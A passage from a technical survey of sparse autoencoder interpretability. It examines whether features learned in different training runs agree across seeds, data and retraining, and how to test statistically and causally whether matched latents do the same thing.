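In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2025) followed features from layer to layer using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They paired the latents of two SAEs so that their weights differed as little as possible. From about layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B onwards, a language model judged that the explanations of many pairs meant the same thing. The similarity faded gradually over about five layers.

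DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialized every SAE in the collection with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depend on this shared seed.

The evidence is mixed on whether the shared seed contributes to the matches. When Balagansky and colleagues paired latents by number, the weights differed a lot, so the original order had not survived intact. But that difference is an average, and a minority of latents could have stayed close to their starting points. Matching was also poor in the early layers, which share the seed too, although uneven sparsity may explain that. Similar explanations for matched latents don't settle the question either, because the residual stream changes gradually, and a direction that barely moved in training could respond to similar text in neighbouring layers. Retraining one layer's SAE with a new seed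 and repeating the match would test this directly.

A shared start is also one possible reason, as noted earlier, for the high decoder cosines that McCann found between separately trained models.

### When the training text changes

Most seed studies change the initial weights and keep the data fixed. Paulo and Belrose also kept the data order fixed, and so did Song and colleagues, according to Brzozowski and Chung (2026), who inspected their code for *Ablating Archetypes*. The resulting scores measure only sensitivity to initialization. Runs on different samples of text would probably agree less.

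One researcher trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 small to compare several sources of variation and reported the results on a web forum. The comparisons below are for layer 8. A latent counts as matched if its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the other dictionary exceeds a fixed cutoff.

| What differs | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Seed, 3,072 latents | 71–83% |
| Seed, 12,288 latents | 55–56% |
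| SAE type | 43–60% |
| Number of active latents | 33–56% |
| Width, searching the larger dictionary | 73–89% |
| Width, searching the smaller dictionary | 22–47% |
| Training text | 6–29% |

Training text made the most difference. The SAEs in the last row had the same seed but agreed far less than SAEs that shared training text but not initial weights. A shared starting point evidently doesn't guarantee agreement. The figures for width are low partly because a one-to-one matching could pair at most 25% of 12,288 latents with 3,072 others.

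The lowest figure, 6%, comes from comparing SAEs trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, with SAEs trained on web text. The content differs, so good SAEs should learn partly different features. Even so, the two comparisons between web-based collections gave only 24% and 29%. Training on two random samples of the same collection would be more like changing the seed.

Training may also have been too short. In one test, only about 70% of latents matched between 100 million and 400 million tokens of training, although the loss had barely changed. The study covers one small model with two seeds, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

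### Drift from retraining alone

Researchers sometimes make runs share a starting point on purpose. To follow features while a language model trains, *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) starts the SAE for each saved checkpoint from the previous checkpoint's SAE, on the grounds that activations change gradually. Each latent keeps its index, so researchers can compare its direction across checkpoints without matching latents.

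The difficulty is that the SAE has also had more training, which moves its latents even if the model stays the same. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* measures this effect. The experiment has two arms:

1. In the real arm, fine-tune the language model and save checkpoints. Retrain the SAE on each checkpoint's activations, starting from the previous SAE.
2. In the null arm, retrain the base SAE by the same recipe on activations from the unchanged base model.
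3. Compare how far the decoder directions move in the two arms.

The real arm has 112 SAEs, covering five fine-tuning runs at four layers. One run used shuffled reward labels. The null arm includes chains of seven retraining steps, so drift can build up as it does in the real arm. For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, retraining accounted for 95.1% of the measured drift, or 91.3% after adjusting for frozen latents. Most of the apparent change in the features would therefore have happened without any fine-tuning.

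Whether one can subtract the null drift depends on how one measures drift. Suppose retraining turns a direction by an angle α and fine-tuning turns it by β in an unrelated direction. For small angles,

$$1 - \cos\alpha\cos\beta \approx (1-\cos\alpha) + (1-\cos\beta),$$

so the two effects add up if drift is one minus the cosine. Angles themselves don't add up this way. For example, a total drift of 0.10 is a turn of about 26 degrees. If fine-tuning causes 4.9% of that drift, its own turn is still nearly 6 degrees. An average can also hide a few latents that fine-tuning moved a long way.

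The researchers repeated the SAE training with different seeds but used the same fine-tuning checkpoints, so the replication doesn't measure how much the share would vary between fine-tuning runs.

Keeping the SAE fixed avoids drift from retraining. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does this and finds that the overlap between the active latents of the tuned and original models falls from 1 to 0.716. Unexplained variance rises only from 52.1% to 53.9%. But the SAE left more than half the variance unexplained even before tuning, and a fixed dictionary can't add a latent for a feature the model acquires later.

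### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, designed an SAE to be more consistent between runs. They had found that TopK SAEs on the vision model DinoV2 reached an average matched cosine of only about 0.5 across four runs. Changing 5 or 10% of the training data had a similar effect to changing the seed. Their remedy was to build each decoder direction from the data:

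$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

The rows of *C* are representative data points, usually the centres of clusters found by the k-means algorithm. Each row of *W* contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, so each row of *WC* is a weighted average of these centres. Λ lets a direction move a limited distance from that average, and the strict version omits Λ. Fel and colleagues report much more stable dictionaries and attribute the improvement to this constraint.

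Brzozowski and Chung trace the improvement to the starting point instead. Every run used the same cluster centres, and *W* started as the identity matrix, so all the decoders were identical before training. To separate the two explanations, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same start without the constraint. The table converts their distances to average matched cosines:

| SAE | Matched cosine, DinoV2 | Matched cosine, Pythia 160M | Explained variance, DinoV2 | Explained variance, Pythia 160M |
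|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

The shared start alone more than accounts for the gain. With the same start, adding the archetypal constraint lowers both agreement and explained variance.

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, which is runs with different starts moving closer together. In a separate experiment on Pythia 160M, they tracked one minus the mean max cosine during training. For archetypal SAEs with random starting weights, this distance fell from 0.88, close to the 0.87 expected from two random dictionaries of this size, to about 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs reached about 0.17, so the archetypal constraint seems to slow convergence, even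 though the archetypal runs shared their cluster centres, which should have helped them agree.

The cosine itself causes a further problem. If the activations have a large average vector, all the cluster centres lean towards it. On Pythia, the average cosine between two different centres was 0.362, and subtracting the mean activation reduced it to 0.002. Suppose every direction in two otherwise unrelated dictionaries shared such a component. If *t* is the cosine between the remaining parts of two directions, their full cosine would be

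$$0.362 + 0.638\,t.$$

The chance level would rise to about 0.45 from about 0.13, the best *t* among 4,096 random candidates in 768 dimensions. Fel and colleagues state that they standardized the data, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. They centred the activations in their own experiments, so the effect of the shared start doesn't depend on this flaw.

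They tested one class of images and one layer of one language model, and did not search over training settings. A start computed from the data can be useful, because anyone who repeats the procedure gets nearly the same dictionary and can reuse its labels. But the resulting agreement isn't evidence that the directions are real features. Computing the cluster centres separately for each run, from different samples of data, would make the test fairer.

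### Thirty-six pairs from nine runs

Pairwise agreement scores are dependent even when every run has its own seed, because two pairs can share a run. In Paulo and Belrose's larger experiment, each of the nine runs appears in eight of the 36 pairs.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes this with a simple model. Let the score for runs *i* and *j* be

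$$x_{ij} = \mu + g_i + g_j + e_{ij},$$

where *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is the effect of run *i* on all its scores and *e*<sub>*ij*</sub> belongs to that pair alone. If these effects are independent, with variances σ<sub>*g*</sub>² and σ<sub>*e*</sub>², the average over all pairs of *M* runs has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{4}{M}\,\sigma_g^2 + \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\,\sigma_e^2.$$

With nine runs, the first term is 4σ<sub>*g*</sub>²/9. Treating the 36 scores as independent would give σ<sub>*g*</sub>²/18, which is one-eighth as large. If differences between runs dominate, the standard error would be too small by a factor of about 2.8.

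The 15-latent SAEs in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* provide a real example. Five runs gave ten average matched cosines, with an overall mean of 0.886. The three lowest, 0.834, 0.837 and 0.850, all involve run 1. A jackknife takes this into account by leaving out one run at a time, together with all its pairs:

| Run left out | Mean of the remaining six pairs |
|---|---|
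| 1 | 0.907 |
| 2 | 0.893 |
| 3 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.880 |
| 5 | 0.874 |

If *m*<sub>(*i*)</sub> is the mean without run *i* and *m̄* is the average of these means, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(m_{(i)}-\bar m\big)^2} \approx 0.025.$$

Treating the ten scores as independent gives a standard error of only 0.013 and a 95% interval of about 0.886 ± 0.03. An interval based on the five runs is wider, at about ± 0.07.

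A bootstrap by run follows the same principle. It draws *M* runs with replacement, forms all the pairs among them, recomputes the average, and repeats this many times. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty. A run drawn twice must not be paired with itself, because that pair would score a perfect 1. With nine runs, one pair in nine on average would match a run with itself, which would raise a shared fraction of 42% to about 48%.

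Statisticians developed these methods for data such as trade between countries, where each country appears in many pairs. *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression* (2023) gives the rule as "resample agents, never dyads", where a dyad is a pair. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2019), in *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays*, prove that suitable bootstraps work as the number of items grows. This result offers little assurance with only five or nine runs, so it helps to report the individual scores as well.

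Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs on a tiny language model and tested whether the SAEs differed more from one another on stories about families than on stories about animals. All ten pairs differed more on the family stories, by 0.026 on average. The standard error was 0.0018 when they considered only the choice of test documents, but about twice as large, 0.0038, for the choice of seeds. With 20 SAEs and 190 pairs, the difference was still clearly above zero. In three larger models with ten seeds each, the intervals for the difference included zero.

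Gerasimov and colleagues compared 95 runs with a single anchor. This gives precise reappearance probabilities for the anchor's latents, but adding more runs can't show how much the stable share would change with another anchor. Resampling also covers only what varied between the runs. If all nine runs used the same text in the same order, the interval reflects how results vary with new initial weights on that text, but not with new text.

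## Whether matched directions do the same thing

Latents from two independent runs can have decoder directions that match far more closely than chance would explain and still behave differently. A decoder direction doesn't determine when the latent fires or what later layers do with what it adds, and anyone who wants to label or remove a latent needs to know both.

### The same direction on different inputs

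Suppose a model's activation is *g* on one input and 3*g* on another, where *g* is a direction of length 1. An SAE can rebuild both inputs with two latents that each add *g*. One fires only on the first input, at strength 1, and the other fires only on the second, at strength 3. An ordinary ReLU encoder can do this. If *z* is the length of the activation, the two latents could compute

$$\max(0,\ 1.5 - 0.5z) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\ 2z - 3),$$

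which gives 1 and 0 when *z* = 1, and 0 and 3 when *z* = 3. The cosine between their decoder directions is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation similarity (the uncentred score ρ from the chapter on matching) is 0.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> are perpendicular and every activation is a multiple of *g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub>. One latent can then add the *g*<sub>1</sub> part and another the *g*<sub>2</sub> part. They always fire together, so ρ is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0. Suvorikova and colleagues use constructions like these to prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even when reconstruction is perfect.

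If two runs both learned the pair of latents that add *g*, all four cosines between the runs would be 1. Matching by decoder direction would then leave two equally good pairings, one of which joins latents that never fire together. Comparing encoder rows as well, as Paulo and Belrose do, would settle this case because the two encoder rows point in opposite directions. It wouldn't help with latents that compute max(0, *z* − 1) and max(0, *z* − 10). Their encoder rows are identical, and only the bias keeps the second inactive on most inputs.

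Latents matched between real dictionaries usually do similar things. Leask and colleagues show a high-cosine pair from GPT-2 SAEs of different widths whose latents fire on the same inputs and make similar next tokens more likely. The stable latents Lim and colleagues studied also tended to fire together with their matches.

The sign of a match also matters, and scores such as PW-MCC ignore it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test model in which a latent pointed roughly opposite to its matched feature. The steering code treated the two as having the same sign, so it pushed the output the wrong way, into a region that a ReLU sets to zero. The measured effect was exactly 0.0 when it should have been positive.

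### From firing to effects

The most direct comparison is to remove each latent and see what changes. Let *F* be the part of the model that turns an activation *a*(*x*) into an output. Removing latent *j*, with strength *h*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*) and direction *d*<sub>*j*</sub>, changes the output by

$$e_j(x) = F\big(a(x) - h_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F\big(a(x)\big).$$

Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity as the cosine between two latents' output changes, taken over all inputs together. If *F* acts like one fixed matrix *J* for changes this small, causal similarity splits into two factors:

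$$s_{\mathrm{causal}} = \rho \cdot \cos(Jd_j,\, Jd_k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad |s_{\mathrm{causal}}| \le \rho.$$

Two latents with an activation similarity of 0.5 can therefore have a causal similarity of at most 0.5, even if their directions are identical. In a real network, *J* changes with the input, so the bound uses a version of ρ that gives more weight to inputs on which the two directions strongly affect the output.

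The cosine in this formula compares the directions after the later layers have acted on them, so it can differ greatly from the decoder cosine. For example, two latents that add *u* + 0.1*v* and *u* − 0.1*v*, where *u* and *v* are perpendicular unit vectors, have a decoder cosine of 0.98. If the later layers discard *u*, only the *v* parts affect the output, and the two latents have opposite effects whenever they fire together. Perpendicular directions can also have the same effect if the later layers map them to the same output.

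Causal similarity in this sense can't detect two latents that share a role but never fire on the same token, like the earlier "lion" latent and the latent for words starting with L. On any token at least one of them is inactive, so removing it changes nothing and the score is 0. The forum post *Looking for feature absorption automatically* proposes searching for latents that have similar effects but fire on different tokens, and reports that the method doesn't work in practice.

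### One latent with several counterparts

A one-to-one matching can't represent a latent that the other run has split in two. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for moving weight from one set of items to another at the lowest total cost. Each latent's weight is its share of its dictionary's energy, where energy is the average squared activation. If *a*<sub>*j*</sub> and *b*<sub>*k*</sub> are the weights in the two dictionaries, the method looks for a table *P* of non-negative amounts that minimizes

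$$\sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\,c_{jk}, \qquad c_{jk} = 2(1-\rho_{jk}), \qquad \sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \quad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k.$$

The total cost measures how much the dictionaries differ, and *P*<sub>*jk*</sub>/*a*<sub>*j*</sub> is the fraction of latent *j* that goes to latent *k*. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) instead computes a separate transport distance for each pair of latents in different layers, then picks the nearest latent.

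Suppose run A has one latent for vehicles, and run B has one for cars and one for boats. All three have the same decoder direction. Cars account for 64% of the vehicle latent's energy and boats for 36%, so the vehicle latent's activation similarity is √0.64 = 0.8 with the car latent and √0.36 = 0.6 with the boat latent. A one-to-one rule would pair vehicles with cars and leave boats with an unrelated partner or none. The transport plan sends 64% of the vehicle latent to cars and 36% to boats. The transport cost is 0.64 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.8 ≈ 0.54, so even a perfect split adds to the measured difference.

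In this small example, the weights alone force the division because the vehicle latent's energy has nowhere else to go. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same partners. Two runs may also give the same feature different amounts of energy. In one real pair, both latents responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of one latent's energy to the other, but this supplied only 54.76% of the receiving latent's energy, so the rest had to come from other latents.

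The method also includes a penalty that makes the plan easier to compute and to analyse statistically, but blurs it by spreading the weight over more partners. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared a Pythia 160M SAE with itself at the penalty used for the larger models, only 28 to 29% of the weight went from a latent to itself. For GPT-2 small, the figure was 77 to 81%. The fractions for Pythia are therefore weak evidence of which latent corresponds to which.

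### What differs between seeds

The tiny language model from the previous chapter has 64 dimensions, and Suvorikova and colleagues gave its SAEs 64 latents, 16 of them active per token. Only about 1% of latents had a counterpart in another run with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. When similarity was measured by activations instead, 29 to 31% had a counterpart at the same cutoff.

Those percentages are hard to compare because the uncentred score can be high by chance for latents that fire often. A quarter of these latents are active on each token. Switching to the Pearson correlation lowered the average matched score from 0.57 to 0.48. Without a shuffled baseline, it is unclear how many of the 29 to 31% are real counterparts.

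For GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and a small story model, they asked which latents cause the disagreement. They sorted each dictionary's latents by energy and divided them into groups with about 50%, 40% and 10% of the total. The top group accounted for only 16 to 29% of the transport cost, while the bottom group, with a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40%. This agrees with the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that stable latents carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction.

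However, half the weight in the comparison falls on the top group, which in these models contained only 2 to 16 latents out of thousands. Few researchers would choose to study these latents, many of which fired on punctuation and common function words. Someone looking for rare features should examine the low-energy group separately.

The method's confidence intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of evaluation documents but not the variation between seeds, which the previous chapter covered. They apply only to costs based on activations or decoder directions, not to causal similarity.

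Even these intervals can miss the true values too often when rare documents have large effects. In a simulation where one document in 200 had a large effect on the result, 95% intervals from samples of 64 documents contained the true values only 27.5% of the time, because most samples contained no such document. With 4,096 documents, coverage rose to 93.5%.

### Removing a latent and its match

Suvorikova and colleagues did not measure causal similarity in their trained SAEs. Li ran such a test on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector per patch. In each of three settings, which combined an encoder, a layer and a width, Li trained five SAEs with different seeds and sampled 128 latents from each. Li then used Hungarian matching on decoder cosine to pair each sampled latent with one in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

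The test removes a latent's contribution from every token, runs the remaining layers, and records how the encoder's output changes. It then does the same for the matched latent. If δ is the change from removing the original latent and δ′ the change from removing its match, the output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2},$$

summed over 500 images that no SAE had trained on. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the original change. A match that has no effect scores 1. One that has the same effect at half strength scores exactly 0.25 and just passes. If the two effects are equally large, they must lie within about 29 degrees of each other. The test isn't symmetric, since a match with twice the original effect scores 1 and fails.

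| Setting | Active latents per token | Both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Passes, random decoders | Passes, SAEs trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 latents | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) | 0 of 3,200 | Not trained |
| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 latents | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 2,560 |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 latents | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) | 0 of 3,200 | 1 of 2,560 |

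Every pair that passed had both an encoder and a decoder cosine above 0.7, the usual cutoff. At DINOv2 layer 6, only a fifth of the pairs were this closely matched, which accounts for most of the failures there. Of those close matches, 41% still failed, compared with 21% for SigLIP and 11% for the narrower SAEs on DINOv2 layer 11. Two cosines above 0.7 are therefore fairly good evidence of a shared effect in one setting but weak evidence in another.

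The pass rate seems to depend on both width and layer. In an earlier trial on DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 latents, 41% of pairs passed. Halving the width raised this to 70%, and moving to layer 6 at the original width lowered it to 12%.

The passes were concentrated in particular latents. At DINOv2 layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled latents passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. If every latent had an independent 12% chance of passing in each SAE, the expected number passing in all four would be less than one.

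### How much the controls rule out

No pair passed with the random decoders, and one in 5,120 passed with the noise-trained SAEs (the chapter on trained controls describes both). Li also tested the trained SAEs with the matches shuffled among the sampled latents. None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, but 11% to 70% of the real pairs for the same latents did.

Random decoders were almost certain to produce no passing pairs. The best match among 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.13, too low for two latents to add nearly the same vectors. Shuffled matches are unlikely to pass for the same reason. The noise-trained SAEs are a stricter control because their directions can adapt to the main axes of the activations. Only one of their pairs passed, which suggests that covariance alone doesn't explain the shared effects, but Li trained no such SAEs for DINOv2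 layer 6, where the fewest real pairs passed.

Li also ran a more informative check on altered copies of the SAEs. In a copy of each SAE, Li moved the encoder rows and their biases to different latents and left every decoder direction in place. Each latent then had a match with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but that match fired according to another latent's encoder. None of the 640 pairs passed in any setting. In a copy that only reordered and rescaled the latents, all 640 passed, as they should.

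### What a match needs at the layer itself

Running the later layers for every removal is slow, so Li also compared what the two latents add at the layer where the SAE sits. Suppose the original latent fires at strengths *h* across all tokens and adds the direction *d*, and its match fires at strengths *h*′ and adds *d*′. Since both directions have length 1, the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the original, is

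$$\frac{\sum\|h'd' - hd\|^2}{\sum h^2} = \frac{\sum h'^2 + \sum h^2 - 2\,(d\cdot d')\sum hh'}{\sum h^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here *c* is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity (Li's "code cosine"), and *r* is the overall size of the match's activations divided by the overall size of the original's. Li calls the result the layer error and applies the same limit of 0.25.

Take a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.9, a code cosine of 0.8 and activations of equal size. The layer error is

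$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.56,$$

so the pair fails clearly, although either cosine would look like a good match by itself. Rescaling the match wouldn't save it. The error is smallest when *r* = *c*ρ, where it equals 1 − (*c*ρ)², or about 0.48 for this pair.

A pair can pass at the layer only if *c*ρ is at least √0.75 ≈ 0.87. A decoder cosine of 0.7 is therefore too low even if the two latents fire in perfect proportion, because the error would be at least 0.51. Later layers can shrink a difference, so a pair that fails narrowly at the layer may still pass at the output.

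The layer error predicted the output test's result well. It was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while a rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines was wrong for 57 to 86. At DINOv2 layer 6, computing the layer error took about a hundredth of a second per pair and the output test took 1.08 seconds, not counting the initial pass through the encoder that both need.

This method can't prevent every mistake. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on images that Li had not used before. The two latents added nearly the same vectors, but the later layers magnified the small difference between them. Anyone relying on the exact effect of removing a latent still needs the output test.

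### Checks added after the results

Li fixed the limit of 0.25, the random-decoder and noise controls, and the cosine-based rule before measuring the three settings. After seeing the main results, Li added the shuffled matches, the layer error, the results at other limits, the analysis of fresh images, a second sample of latents, and a test on the encoder's single vector for the whole image.

Li had also planned three comparisons in advance. In the first, matched pairs passed more often than control pairs by the required margin in every setting. The second compared how often the output test gave the same result on two halves of the images with how often it agreed with the cosine rule. The output test agreed with itself clearly more often in only one setting, where a single pair made the difference, and that result didn't hold on fresh images.

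The remaining comparison was meant to test whether latents that pass keep their meaning in the other run. Li tried to name each latent after the type of object on which it mostly fired, but more than nine in ten latents had no such object in any setting. The study shows that the effects of removing many latents carry over from one seed to another, but it doesn't show whether a latent's label would also carry over.

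### Is the output test too strict?

A limit of 0.25 may be stricter than most purposes require, but most pairs that fail it also fail at 0.5. Doubling the limit raised the share of passing pairs only from 12% to 16%, from 41% to 46% and from 70% to 75%.

Replacing the single matched latent with a weighted sum of latents, as in the chapter on subspaces, raised the number of passing pairs by only 41 to 62 per setting. This suggests that requiring a single partner is not the main reason pairs fail the test, although weighted sums can miss a shared subspace.

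A test based on a model's task can be much more lenient. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studies a model that estimates the direction a neutrino came from. In each of four seeds, the researchers found the latent with a particular role related to brightness. Removing it changed the angular error by 11.6 to 14.8 degrees. That is good evidence of a recurring role, but two removals could both move the estimate by 12 degrees in different directions, which Li's test would count as different effects.

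The forum post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports a looser kind of agreement. Removing the 50 highest-scoring latents from a language model lowered performance by 10.1, 18.8 or 12.2 percentage points, depending on the SAE's seed. The individual latents differed between seeds, but every seed's top five included one that responded to the second occurrence of a recent token.

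The right standard depends on the use. If the goal is to replace one latent with another in an intervention, it is reasonable to require nearly equal effects. To claim that both runs represent repeated tokens, it would be enough to show that some latent in each run responds to them. If several latents carry the same information, removing one may change little because the others remain, which *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives as a reason to prefer steering. But steering pushes activations outside their normal range, and the experimenter has to choose how hard to push.

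The results were similar on different images. Repeating the test on 500 new images gave 316, 1,045 and 1,783 passing pairs, compared with 304, 1,057 and 1,790 originally. When both sets of images were split in half, about 97% of pairs got the same verdict on all four halves. A second sample of latents gave similar shares of passing pairs. When the test measured only the vector for the whole image, which a classifier would use, 13 to 69% of pairs passed.

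However, these images are all everyday photographs from one collection, which also supplied the 4,000 photographs the SAEs learned from. Two latents that agree on street scenes and kitchens could still respond differently to medical scans or satellite images. In Suvorikova and colleagues' tiny language model, even a new story topic changed how well the same SAEs agreed.
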